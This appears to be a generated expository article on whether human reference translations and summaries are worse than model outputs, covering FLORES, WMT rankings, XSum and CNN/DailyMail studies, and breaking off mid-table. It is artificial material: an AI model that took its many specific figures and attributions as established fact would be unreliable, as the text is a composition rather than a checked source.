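# When human reference outputs are worse than model outputs in supervised alignment

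## Human references and how models learn from them

A reference is a text that a person wrote for a particular input, such as a translation of a sentence, a summary of an article, a program that meets a specification or an answer to a question. Developers train language models to reproduce references, and they also judge models by how close their outputs come to them. Both practices assume that the human text is at least as good as what the model would otherwise have written. That assumption was safe when models were weak, but it no longer always holds in translation, summarisation and some kinds of programming. Where it fails, training on references can make a good model worse, and scoring against them can penalise its best outputs.

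*Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from FLORES-200, a translation test set that covers about 200 languages. The input is a Chinese sentence about Michel Martelly, then president of Haiti, and the country's Provisional Electoral Council (CEP). The English reference reads "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years." GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, and ALMA-13B-LoRA, a smaller model specialised for translation, both wrote out the council's full name, which appears in the Chinese. Xu and colleagues conclude that the reference leaves out information and that the models did better.

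That is correct when judged against the Chinese sentence, but the Chinese "source" is itself a translation of the English "reference". *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (Goyal, Gao and colleagues, 2021) explains that every sentence in the set, which FLORES-200 extends, came from English-language Wikimedia sites and was translated by professionals into the other languages. *Fingerspelling within Sign Language Translation* (Tanzer, 2024) reprints the English sentences in order, and the preceding one is "Martelly swore in a new Provisional Electoral Council (CEP) of nine members yesterday." A reader of the article therefore already had the council's full name. The reader also knew that this was the fifth council under Martelly, who appointed such bodies as president (Reuters' *Haiti's president appoints new electoral council* (2014) covers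 one of those occasions). The Chinese translator turned this into Martelly's fifth selection *for* the council, and GPT-4 translated the mistake faithfully. ALMA has Martelly "selected by" the council, which matches neither the English nor the Chinese.

The human error, then, is in the Chinese. The reference is a worse translation of it than GPT-4's version, but it is the only one of the three English sentences that is true about Haiti.

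This reversal also happens with test sets other than FLORES. Human translation is expensive, and *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2019) describes reusing one test set in both directions as common. The practice probably inflates machine translation scores. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) re-examined a Chinese–English test set of 2,001 sentences, half originally Chinese and half originally English, and found that human evaluators gave machine translation higher scores when the Chinese input was itself a translation. Translated text has a less varied vocabulary and tends to be simpler, which makes it easier to translate again. Goyal and colleagues anticipated the problem but guessed that it would matter little for languages with scarce data, where systems still made severe mistakes, a situation very different from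 GPT-4 translating Chinese into English.

### What the training loss does

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Developers first train it on a vast body of general text. The usual next step, as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) describe in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on pairs of an input and a demonstration. A demonstration is a reference written to show the model how to respond. In their example, the input asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment, and the demonstration is a polite apology. They call the writer an "expert" in their mathematics, though they note that the expert is sometimes another strong model.

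Write $x$ for the input, $y$ for the reference, $y_1$ to $y_T$ for its tokens, and $p_\theta$ for the probabilities that the model assigns when its adjustable parameters are $\theta$. Each pair has a loss, the negative log-likelihood of its reference, and SFT looks for the parameters that make the average loss over all pairs as small as possible. For one pair the loss is

$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = -\log p_\theta(y_1 \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) - \dots - \log p_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

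Training raises the probability that the model gives to each token of the reference, given the input and the reference tokens before it. Suppose a reference has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The whole reference has probability 0.36, and the loss is $-\ln 0.36 \approx 1.02$. If training raises the first two probabilities to 0.9 as well, the loss falls to about 0.32.

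*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) expresses the same objective as a target distribution at every position. That distribution gives probability 1 to the reference's token and 0 to every other token, whether that token is gibberish, a near-synonym, or the start of a better sentence.

In the Martelly pair, treating each word as a token for simplicity, if the starting model (the model before this round of training) gives 0.6 to "time" and 0.02 to "CEP" after "It is Martelly's fifth", the loss on "CEP" is $-\ln 0.02 \approx 3.9$. Training then raises the probability of "CEP" and lowers that of the alternatives, including "time". The formula doesn't measure how good the reference is or how good the model's own continuation would have been. On this pair the model can lower its loss only by memorising the sentence or by learning to depart from its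 input. This is a practical concern because ALMA's training data included part of FLORES-200.

### Scores, preferences and rewards

The second use of references, evaluating outputs, has a similar limit. A reference-based metric automatically scores an output by comparing it with a reference. BLEU, the best-known such metric for translation, counts the word sequences the two share. An exact copy of the reference gets the maximum score, so improving on the reference can only lower an output's score.

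A reference-free metric, also called quality estimation, computes its score from the input and the output alone. That lets researchers score the human reference as if it were one more system's output, which is how Xu and colleagues compared references with models across FLORES-200. The price is that the metric's own mistakes go unchecked by any human text, and that a faulty input misleads it. References have not become useless for scoring either: the full title of Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, reports that they "Still Help". (WMT is the field's yearly Conference on Machine Translation.)

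Other methods do without a single correct text. A preference pair consists of two outputs for one input, with a label for the better one. The label can come from a person, a metric or a model judge, which is a language model that a researcher prompts to compare outputs. A reward is a number that stands for the quality of an output. A test can supply it, for instance 1 if a program passes and 0 if it fails, or people can assign it, or a separate model can learn it from preference pairs. For the last of these the standard link is the Bradley–Terry formula, which Zeng and colleagues trace to older statistical models of how people choose:

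$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $\succ$ means "wins against". Two outputs with equal rewards each win half the time, while an output whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73% of the time. The same formula applies to the human reference, which can be either the winner or the loser in a pair. The training data that Xu and colleagues built included both cases.

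### Where references come from

People write references under very different conditions, and how much it means for a model to beat one depends on which conditions those were.

Some references are web text written for another purpose. The standard example is XSum, a widely used summarisation dataset. *What is this Article about?* (2019) explains that the dataset's makers collected 226,711 archived BBC articles, each of which opens with an introductory sentence labelled in the page's HTML. They used that sentence as the summary and the rest of the article as the document. But a journalist expects readers to see the opening sentence together with the rest, and has no reason to repeat every name and figure further down. As a result, the summary often contains phrases that the document lacks, as *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) points out. SFT on such pairs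 trains a model to add details that it cannot find in its input. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) finds that hallucination, the production of content that the input does not support, is a problem on this dataset. If a model writes better summaries than these references, that is weak evidence that it summarises better than people do, because the journalists did not write the sentences as summaries of the remaining text.

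Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks through online platforms, at least know what they are writing and what it is for, and they can be instructed to stick to the input. But they are usually not specialists, and being paid per item encourages them to work quickly, so quality depends heavily on the instructions, the pay and how carefully their work is checked.

References commissioned from professionals should be the hardest to beat. *No Language Left Behind* (2022) reports that translators for FLORES-200 were vetted and that separate reviewers, native speakers of the target language, assessed their work. Goyal and colleagues had earlier required a quality score of at least 90 out of 100 before accepting a language, and 45 languages needed re-translation. The most significant problem their automatic checks found was that some translators submitted the output of public translation engines,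 which the guidelines forbade. The checks flagged a sentence if it closely matched one engine's output and, where a second engine covered the language, matched that one much less. The researchers sent back any set in which more than 10% of the sentences failed. The filter presumably missed some lightly edited machine output, so even a commissioned "human" reference may be partly machine-translated.

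### What "worse" can mean

The claim that references are worse than model outputs can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

Saying that references are worse than model outputs may mean that they have a lower average score when both are rated on the same scale. It may also mean that the model's output is better than the reference on some share of inputs. That share can matter even if it is below half, and ties make it harder to interpret, since a model that beats 40% of references may equal many of the others. Or it may mean that references contain errors when checked against the source. This last meaning doesn't involve a comparison with a model, so a reference can be full of errors and still be the best translation available.

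In *Languages Still Left Behind*, Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025) report that some reference translations misrepresent the source text. They asked one native speaker per language to check the first 50 development sentences of FLORES+, the current version of FLORES-200. The annotators marked 34 of the 50 translations as correct in Japanese, 27 in Asante Twi, 12 in South Azerbaijani and 1 in Jinghpaw, a language of northern Myanmar. Critical errors, which make a translation unfit for use, numbered 4 in Japanese and 13 in Jinghpaw. In one English sentence, a photogenic politician was "more style than substance", but in the Japanese translation he looked better in photographs than in person.

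One annotator per language is limited evidence, and the faults vary in type. Most of those in South Azerbaijani concern spelling, often a missing invisible character that separates letters. The study still shows that professional commissioning and a 90% threshold do not guarantee clean references, even in a language as well resourced as Japanese. It does not establish whether a model would have done better, and there is reason to doubt it for Jinghpaw, where models have so little text to learn from.

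The three readings can lead to different conclusions from the same data. Suppose ten sentences are each scored from 0 to 100, with 5 points deducted for a minor slip and 50 for a dropped "not". The references have a minor slip in each of the first eight sentences and none in the last two. The model makes no errors in the first eight and drops a "not" in each of the last two.

| | References | Model |
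|---|---|---|
| Score on each of sentences 1–8 | 95 | 100 |
| Score on each of sentences 9–10 | 100 | 50 |
| Average score | 96 | 90 |
| Sentences won | 2 | 8 |
| Sentences with an error | 8 | 2 |

The model wins 80% of the comparisons and makes errors in far fewer sentences, but its average score is still six points lower. This is possible because a comparison records which output is better but not by how much. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) makes the same point about votes in general, which don't show whether the voter felt strongly or was merely breaking a tie. Average reward and win rate do agree if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, but *Preference learning made easy* (2025) notes that those choices need not follow it.

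A system's average score and how often it beats the reference also diverge in real data. When Xu and colleagues scored translations into English with the reference-free metric XCOMET, GPT-4 had a higher average than ALMA (94.66 against 92.68) but beat the reference less often (54.25% against 60.17%). *REBEAL* (2026), which examines the human references in WMT's professional error annotations, accordingly reports both the reference's rank among all the systems in its campaign and the share of its segments with at least one error.

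Which reading matters depends on what a developer can do. A developer who must train on either all the references or all the model's outputs should look at the average, and so should keep the references in the ten-sentence example. The share of items where the model's output is better matters more if the developer can tell which output is better for each item. Choosing the better text each time would produce a training set with an average of 100, higher than the average for the references or the model's outputs alone.

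## Human translations ranked by professional evaluators

Translation is a good place to look for human references that score below model outputs, because WMT has scored both on the same scale for years. Those scores depend on how well evaluators can tell a good translation from a bad one, which researchers questioned before they turned to the references.

### The dispute over human parity

In 2018 Hassan, Aue and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that evaluators' scores for their translation system did not differ significantly from those for professional translations. Half of the Chinese text in the test set had itself been translated from English.

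Two groups soon repeated the comparison under stricter conditions. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators to choose between the human and the machine version of either single sentences or whole documents. The translators favoured the human version more strongly when they saw whole documents. This may be because evaluators who see only one sentence can't notice that a system has translated the same name in two different ways. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found that the evidence for parity disappeared once they kept only the sentences originally written in Chinese. Professional translators in their study also agreed with each other more than non-experts did, and were better at distinguishing human from machine output. The study also found important problems in the human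 translations.

In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had professional translators mark errors in English–German and Chinese–English translations from WMT's 2020 campaign, with the full document in view. Crowd workers had ranked some systems level with human translators or above them. The professionals ranked the translations substantially differently and clearly preferred the human ones. Both groups judged the same translations, so the earlier finding of parity was at least partly due to the choice of evaluators.

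### From marked errors to ranks

For each language pair, WMT's organisers usually commission a human translation of the test texts. They add it to the outputs of research teams, commercial services and general-purpose language models, and evaluators score it as one more anonymous system. In 2025 all the texts were originally in the source language (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*), so a reversal like the one in the Martelly sentence could not occur.

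One of WMT's two scoring procedures is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which professional translators mark each error with a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. A fixed formula turns these marks into a penalty. Freitag and colleagues assign 5 points to a major error, 1 to a minor error, 0.1 to a minor punctuation error and 25 to a passage that is not a translation at all. A segment with one major and three minor errors therefore has a penalty of 8. A system's score is its average penalty, so lower is better.

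Error Span Annotation (ESA) drops the error categories. Evaluators mark minor and major errors, then score the segment, usually a paragraph, from 0 to 100. Only the score enters the ranking. Evaluators mark errors first so that they look closely at the translation before scoring it.

Small differences between average scores may be due to chance, so Kocmi and colleagues compare each pair of systems with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. It uses the difference in score on each segment to test whether one system wins more often, and by more, than chance would explain. Each system then gets a range of ranks, bounded by the nearest significantly better system above and the nearest significantly worse one below. Systems with overlapping ranges share a cluster. For English–Ukrainian, the winning cluster is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (90.3) and two systems from competing teams, Algharb (90.0) and Wenyiil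 (89.5). All three have the range 1–3, and no other system's range overlaps theirs. The human translation scored 87.3 and has the range 5–8.

### The record from 2022 to 2024

*REBEAL* combines the MQM annotations from three years of campaigns. Scores can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the evaluators, guidelines and texts changed.

| Year | Language pair | Rank of reference | Reference penalty | Best system's penalty | Reference segments with an error |
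|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English–German | 1 of 16 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 30% |
| 2022 | English–Russian | 1 of 16 | 1.22 | 1.47 | 41% |
| 2022 | English–Chinese | 1 of 13 | 1.42 | 1.57 | 86% |
| 2023 | English–German | 1 of 13 | 3.09 | 3.81 | 59% |
| 2023 | Hebrew–English | 1 of 13 | 1.18 | 1.33 | 30% |
| 2023 | Chinese–English | 12 of 16 | 4.86 | 2.10 | 87% |
| 2024 | English–German | 6 of 19 | 1.96 | 1.69 | 42% |
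| 2024 | English–Spanish | 8 of 15 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 19% |
| 2024 | Japanese–Chinese | 2 of 15 | 1.38 | 1.25 | 32% |

The reference came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023 and in none of the three in 2024. The other pairs changed between years, so English–German, the only pair included every year, gives the cleanest comparison over time. Its reference fell from first place to sixth. The change in the overall counts is weaker evidence of a trend than it looks, both because the pairs changed and because some of the 2024 losses were narrow. The gap was 0.13 in Japanese–Chinese, equivalent to one minor error in every eight segments, and 0.43 in English–Spanish, equivalent to one major error in about twelve.

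A higher error share in the last column does not always mean a lower rank. In 2022, 86% of the English–Chinese reference segments contained a marked error, yet the reference ranked first. The 2024 English–Spanish reference had errors in only 19% of its segments but ranked eighth. The error share depends partly on how strictly evaluators marked. *REBEAL* notes that the two pairs with the highest shares for the reference also had the highest error counts for the machine translations.

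Many of the marked errors concern style and fluency, and evaluators almost never rated these as major. Additions were rarer, with a median rate across the nine pairs of about 22 per thousand reference segments, but evaluators rated roughly half of them as major. Additions are probably more harmful for training, as with the unsupported details in XSum.

Some of the human rankings also need qualification. The Hebrew–English reference of 2023 was probably corrected machine translation. The English–German campaign included two professional references in both 2022 and 2024. They ranked first and third in 2022 and sixth and ninth in 2024, so the choice of translator changed the human rank by two or three places.

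The 2024 references did better under ESA. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, found the reference in the winning cluster in 7 of 11 language pairs, and they already knew that the English–Hindi reference was poor. This conflicts with the MQM results less than it seems to, because a reference can be in the winning cluster without having the best average, while *REBEAL* counts only first places.

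### The 2025 results

In 2025 the human translation was in the winning cluster for 6 of the 15 pairs that had one. Four of those six came from the 13 pairs with ESA scores:

| Language pair (ESA) | Human | Best system | Difference | Systems above the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | +9.9 | 0 |
| English–Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | +4.3 | 0 |
| English–Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | +3.4 | 0 |
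| English–Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | +1.5 | 0 |
| English–Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | −0.2 | 1 |
| English–Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | −2.3 | 1 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 | −2.8 | 4 |
| English–Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | −3.0 | 6 |
| English–Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | −4.2 | 3 |
| English–Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | −5.5 | 5 |
| English–Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | −6.3 | 10 |
| Czech–German | 82.8 | 90.7 | −7.9 | 8 |
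| English–Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | −12.9 | 9 |

The other two came from the only two language pairs with MQM scores. In Japanese–Chinese, the human translation ranked first alone, with a penalty of 3.5 against 4.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In English–Korean, it had the lowest penalty (1.9), but the differences from Gemini and Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT were not statistically significant. With these results added, the MQM record does not show a steady decline, because the Japanese–Chinese reference had ranked second a year earlier.

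The human wins don't follow a simple pattern. They include Japanese as well as Icelandic and Estonian, two small languages where one would expect models to be weaker. (For Icelandic, the text of the 2025 findings puts the human lead at 20 points, about twice the lead in the ranking table.) In Egyptian Arabic, many systems answered in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, and several that did well elsewhere scored below 5, so the ranking probably depends a lot on who wrote in the right dialect. In Maasai, everyone scored below 10, so ranking first means little.

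Comparing one human translation with the best of about eighteen systems favors the systems, because the best of many will be partly lucky. Comparing it with one system chosen in advance for every language pair removes that advantage. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a higher average than the human translation in nine of the fifteen pairs, the same nine in which the human translation fell outside the winning cluster.

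The choice of texts probably didn't favour the systems either. For news, social media and speech, the organisers kept the documents that an automatic estimator predicted to be hardest to translate. Evaluators then scored the half of the test set on which the systems' translations differed most. Such texts are also hard for people, and Kocmi and colleagues say that good references were especially difficult to obtain that year. For Czech speech, however, the translators first corrected the automatic transcript against the video, and the human translation still lost in both language pairs.

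### How much a lost place means

Clusters show whether a difference is detectable, not how large it is. The Maasai translation missed the winning cluster by 0.2 points on a 100-point scale. The English–Chinese translation is in the second cluster, but ten systems have higher average scores. It shares a cluster with most of them only because each system's range overlaps with the next one's, in a chain from second place to eighteenth.

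A low rank can also mean that a particular agency did poor work. In 2025, a different partner sponsored each language pair, and several agencies produced the translations. The Russian reference, which lost by the widest margin, also got the lowest scores when the organisers checked the references with model judges. They point out that WMT translations don't go through the revision that a sworn translation or published book would. The Russian results therefore show that nine systems beat what WMT's translators delivered, but they are much weaker evidence of what a good Russian translator could do with more time. For training data, the comparison with delivered translations is often the relevant one, since developers also buy their references from agencies.

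The term "professional" covers a wide range of evaluators. Translators with up to 25 years of experience scored Icelandic, while for Russian, Ukrainian, Serbian and Arabic, WMT used bilingual paid crowdworkers who had performed well on their platform. The crowdworkers scoring English–Ukrainian took 23 seconds per segment on average, although a typical segment had around a hundred English words. Czech–German and English–Czech each had only one evaluator.

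In *Hy-MT3*, a report on Tencent's translation models, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much such scores vary. Ten professional annotators each scored the same 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100. The standard deviation of the ten scores for each translation averaged 15.6 points. If ratings varied this much but independently, averaging 400 of them, about the number each WMT system received, would reduce the uncertainty in a system's score to about 0.8 points. Random disagreement therefore can't explain a deficit of 12.9 points, or even one of 5. But ratings are independent only if many people give them. If one evaluator dislikes how the human translator writes, averaging 400 of that evaluator's ratings won't remove the effect of the dislike, which could account for some of the 7.9-point loss in Czech–German.

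*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) repeated the English–Japanese evaluation while testing a procedure in which professional translators see several translations of the same document side by side. It reused translations from WMT 2025, including the human one that had won by 3.4 points. The human translation came fifth of ten when evaluators saw one translation at a time, tied for fourth when they saw two, and came third when they saw three or four. It trailed the leader by between 1.4 and 5 points. The sample had only 97 segments and no fiction, so the new ranking doesn't refute the old one, but it suggests that a three-point lead may disappear when the texts and evaluators change.

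WMT adopted contrastive human evaluation for its 2026 campaign, but that campaign doesn't extend the series of rankings. WMT (2026) planned to provide no human reference for many language pairs, and most of the references that do exist are machine translations that people corrected. Their rank would therefore no longer compare human translation from scratch with a model.

### Accuracy, fluency and literal translation

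Evaluators who mark errors against a source may favour translations that stay close to it. A translator who recasts a sentence so that it reads naturally gives them more to object to than a system that follows the original phrase by phrase, so some human references may score lower because of changes that improve them.

*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (RATE), by Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), evaluated English–Russian translations of 497 segments from WMT 2024, comparing the human reference with the seven best systems. Thirteen professional translators, chosen through tests and interviews, marked errors on a severity scale from 1 to 5 and then gave separate scores for accuracy and fluency. They had no time limit and took a median of 6.3 minutes per segment for each translation, compared with 34 seconds for WMT's evaluators. They found 4.66 errors per segment, compared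 with 0.65 in WMT's evaluation.

With that much attention, the human reference came third in accuracy and first in fluency:

| | Accuracy | Fluency | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 80.8 | 87.1 | 83.9 |
| Dubformer | 83.7 | 84.1 | 83.9 |
| Claude 3.5 | 82.4 | 78.8 | 80.6 |

Which translation is best depends on how accuracy and fluency are weighted. If they count equally, the reference is level with Dubformer's system. When Popov and colleagues converted the same annotations into MQM penalties, the reference fell to third, behind Dubformer and Anthropic's Claude 3.5. When they added up the severities instead, the three were statistically tied. The reference ranks lower under MQM because most major errors concern meaning and each counts as much as five minor ones. ESA also tends to favor accuracy, since its guidelines describe the scale in terms of how much meaning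 the translation preserves.

Most of the study's authors work at Yandex, which had a system in the comparison, but it finished in the middle of the table, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. The larger limitation is that the study covers one reference in one language pair. The study also changed several things at once. A second group of evaluators, who had less training than the experts but followed WMT's own ESA procedure, took about two and a half minutes per segment and found five times as many errors as WMT's evaluators. This suggests that much of the difference came from the evaluators and the time they took, as in the study by Freitag and colleagues. The second group's scores still put the reference third, so more careful work alone did not restore it to first place.

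WMT's 2025 findings include a similar but smaller check for Serbian. A machine translation researcher with experience of human translation rechecked 40 documents, marking unusually idiomatic passages as well as errors. The researcher found that the official evaluators had missed some nonexistent words and flagged some correct passages. About 4.2% of the words in the human translation were in idiomatic passages, against about 3.5% for Gemini and 1% or less for most systems. Counting these passages in its favour moved the human translation from sixth place to third. Gemini stayed ahead, with fewer errors and better scores in both rounds. A preference for literal translation can explain part of the human translation's lower score in Serbian, but apparently not all of it.

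### Literary translation

Fiction should show the difference most clearly, because a literary translation can be free of errors and still fail. WMT's 2025 results seem to contradict this, since literary texts were the easiest domain and the best English–Japanese system averaged 98.4 on them. But Kocmi and colleagues warn that evaluators who look for errors may give high marks to a translation that misses the author's voice. The English text was also an amateur story from a fan fiction site, and an agency made the reference translation, so the results don't compare the systems with a published literary translator.

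By contrast, human translations have ranked above machine output in studies that use published translations. In *Exploring Document-Level Literary Machine Translation with Parallel Paragraphs from World Literature* (Thai, Karpinska and colleagues, 2022), expert literary translators preferred published translations of paragraphs from novels to machine translations 84% of the time. That figure is out of date because the systems were from 2022. *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (Zhang, Zhao and Eger, 2025) included large language models such as GPT-4o and still found published human translations better. The models' versions were more literal and less varied. The evaluation method again affected the results. Student evaluators using MQM often failed to prefer the human translation, while professional translators who gave a simple overall score nearly always preferred it.

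Evidence from less prestigious fiction points the other way. Wu and colleagues (2024), in *(Perhaps) Beyond Human Translation*, had language model agents translate Chinese web novels together, in roles such as translator and editor. Readers preferred the result to the human reference. They saw only the English, so they could judge how well it read but not whether it was faithful. This is close to the reverse of the RATE result, in which people judged the human version more fluent and the best systems more accurate. The difference most likely comes from the references, since web novels often get quick, cheap translations, whereas the novels in the other two studies had translators, editors and publishers behind them. GPT-4o is also more than two years old, so the size of the remaining gap for current models is uncertain.

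## Human summaries compared with model summaries

WMT's translators set out to translate, but many of the reference summaries that models have beaten were written for a purpose other than summarizing. Early comparisons relied heavily on two datasets of such summaries. XSum uses the opening sentences of BBC articles, and CNN/DailyMail (CNN/DM) uses the bullet-point highlights that the two news sites publish with their articles.

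### References scraped from news sites

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023), Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues had crowd workers rate 100 references from each dataset alongside summaries by ten language models. Three workers rated each summary, marking whether the article supported it (faithfulness) and scoring its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. The strongest model overall was Instruct Davinci, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions.

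| | Judged faithful | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM references | 84% | 3.20 | 3.94 |
| Instruct Davinci on CNN/DM | 99% | 4.15 | 4.60 |
| XSum references | 37% | 4.13 | 3.00 |
| Instruct Davinci on XSum | 97% | 4.41 | 4.28 |

Most of the other systems also beat the references. The raters apparently read each XSum article without its opening sentence, so any detail that appeared only there counted against the reference. The 37% for XSum therefore doesn't mean that BBC journalists get most of their facts wrong.

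*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent something in the document, from extrinsic ones, which add something the document does not contain. In one example, the article reports that the Conservatives have picked Zac Goldsmith to run for mayor of London. The reference dates the election to 2016, which is true but does not appear in the rest of the article. A model fine-tuned on XSum also gave the right year, but it called the candidate "Zac Goldwin" and said he was running for Labour. More than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in the study were false. Models had learned from the journalists' summaries to add facts, but often lacked the knowledge to get them right. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) therefore labels each name or other entity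 in a summary separately for whether it comes from the article and whether it is true.

The CNN/DM references have a different problem. They are bullet points that don't form a coherent paragraph. One reference begins with a "rare tote" but doesn't mention its maker, Hermès, until the last sentence. *References Matter* (2025) compared 100 of these scraped references with ten summaries of each article written by crowd workers. On measures that count shared word sequences, the scraped references were less similar to the crowd workers' summaries than almost every system's output was.

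Models that imitate poor references also produce worse summaries. When Zhang and colleagues put five XSum references into Instruct Davinci's prompt as examples, the share of its summaries that raters judged faithful fell from 97% to 77%. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) tested models fine-tuned on the two datasets. On about 30% of recent BBC articles, the XSum-trained version of the BRIO model produced obviously broken summaries, such as the photo credit "All images: Strule Shared Education Campus". It had been trained only on articles without their first sentence. Goyal and colleagues replaced these outputs by hand where they could, but readers still chose GPT-3's summary as the best for 57% of the BBC articles and BRIO's for 20%.

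This study included no human summaries, though people often cite it as evidence that readers prefer GPT-3's summaries to human ones. A model trained on good references can still write summaries that lose to GPT-3's, so the vote is better evidence about the effect of training on these references than about their quality.

### New summaries from paid writers

To compare a model with people whose task was to write summaries, Zhang and colleagues hired six freelance writers with experience writing blog posts or product descriptions. The writers received the complete articles and earned $4 for each summary of about 50 words. Each summary took them 12 to 15 minutes. Raters judged 93% of the writers' summaries faithful, compared with 98% for Instruct Davinci and 64% for the scraped references. The writers scored slightly higher than the model on coherence (4.39 against 4.26) and slightly lower on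 relevance (4.26 against 4.40).

Six evaluators then compared 100 pairs directly, and their choices split evenly between the writers and the model. They hardly agreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Each evaluator had a fairly stable preference, but these preferences cancelled out across the group. The summaries differed a lot in style. Passages copied from the article averaged 12 words in the model's summaries and 2 in the writers'. One writer, who also served as an evaluator, chose the model's summary 57% of the time despite writing in the other style. If people write one way and prefer another, that is a reason to train on their preferences instead of their writing, as Stiennon and colleagues had done for summaries in 2020.

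The original human summaries did much worse than the model's, but new summaries written for pay did about as well. Because this comparison used a model from 2022 and generalists working quickly, it doesn't show how newer models or better-paid writers would have done.

### Other kinds of text

*Summarization is (Almost) Dead* is the title that Pu, Gao and Wan (2023) gave to a comparison over five tasks. They collected 50 new inputs for each task, too recent for the models to have seen in training, and two graduate students per task compared the summaries in pairs. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all beat the human references on every task. Annotators also counted the sentences with hallucinations:

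| Task | Human references | Share extrinsic | GPT-4 | Share extrinsic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single news article | 13 | 62% | 8 | 50% |
| Several news articles | 62 | 73% | 5 | 40% |
| Summary in another language | 15 | 33% | 16 | 38% |
| Dialogue | 15 | 53% | 5 | 40% |
| Computer code | 46 | 89% | 9 | 33% |

The human summaries contain 151 errors in total and the model summaries 43, but two tasks account for 108 of the human errors. Most of the references were again taken from existing text. For the three English news and dialogue tasks, Pu and colleagues followed the methods used to build existing datasets, including CNN/DM. For the cross-lingual task, a linguistics student corrected output from Google Translate, so those references were only partly human-written.

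In *Can Large Language Model Summarizers Adapt to Diverse Scientific Communication Goals?* (Fonseca and Cohen, 2024), two students compared summaries of 30 scientific papers, judging from the abstracts alone. For each paper, they chose the best and worst of three summaries, one written by a human and two by models. Model summaries got 83% of the votes for best, compared with the 67% expected by chance. Human summaries got 36% of the votes for worst, close to the 33% expected by chance. The students barely agreed on which summary was best (their kappa, a similar measure to alpha, was 0.06).

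The human texts in this study came from peer reviews, and reviewers make different choices about what to mention. Nearly two thirds of the reasons evaluators gave for voting a summary best were about coverage. Fonseca and Cohen think these differences in purpose can sway evaluators as much as quality does, and write that their aim is "not to claim that LLM summaries are superior".

The gap nearly closes when the references are of more consistent quality. *References Matter* used 48 documents from GUMSum, a collection of texts in 12 genres. Each document had five one-sentence summaries, which people wrote to detailed guidelines. Three master's students scored these and summaries by four models from 1 to 5. The human average was behind the best model by 0.21 points on coherence, 0.13 on consistency with the source, 0.12 on fluency and 0.04 on relevance. On consistency, the human summaries tied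 with Claude 3.5's and beat those of two small open models. A given human summary was the students' favourite 9% of the time and their least favourite 10% of the time, where an equal share would be 11%. With five human summaries per document, the favourite was a human summary for about 45% of the documents.

### A large study in which people won

The strongest evidence for human references is *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, June 2026), which compared references from five datasets with summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. For each of 1,820 inputs, three crowd workers saw the source and six unlabelled summaries in random order. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 on informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked all six. The human reference ranked above the model in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending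 on the model. It led by an average of 0.17 to 0.51 points on informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT and Claude led on coherence by 0.13 to 0.25 points.

Models may have seen the published references during training, so Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with newly written ones. They hired 81 crowd workers to summarise 24 inputs from each dataset. The workers got the same instructions as the models, had up to two hours per summary, and could not use AI tools. The table gives the human score minus the five models' average score on these inputs, first for the original reference and then for the new summary.

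| Dataset | Input | Original reference | Informativeness | Faithfulness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSum | Chinese web novels | Editors' synopses | +0.40, +0.45 | +0.34, +0.38 | −0.10, −0.08 |
| SciNews | Research papers | News articles | +0.34, +0.43 | +0.37, +0.45 | −0.11, −0.08 |
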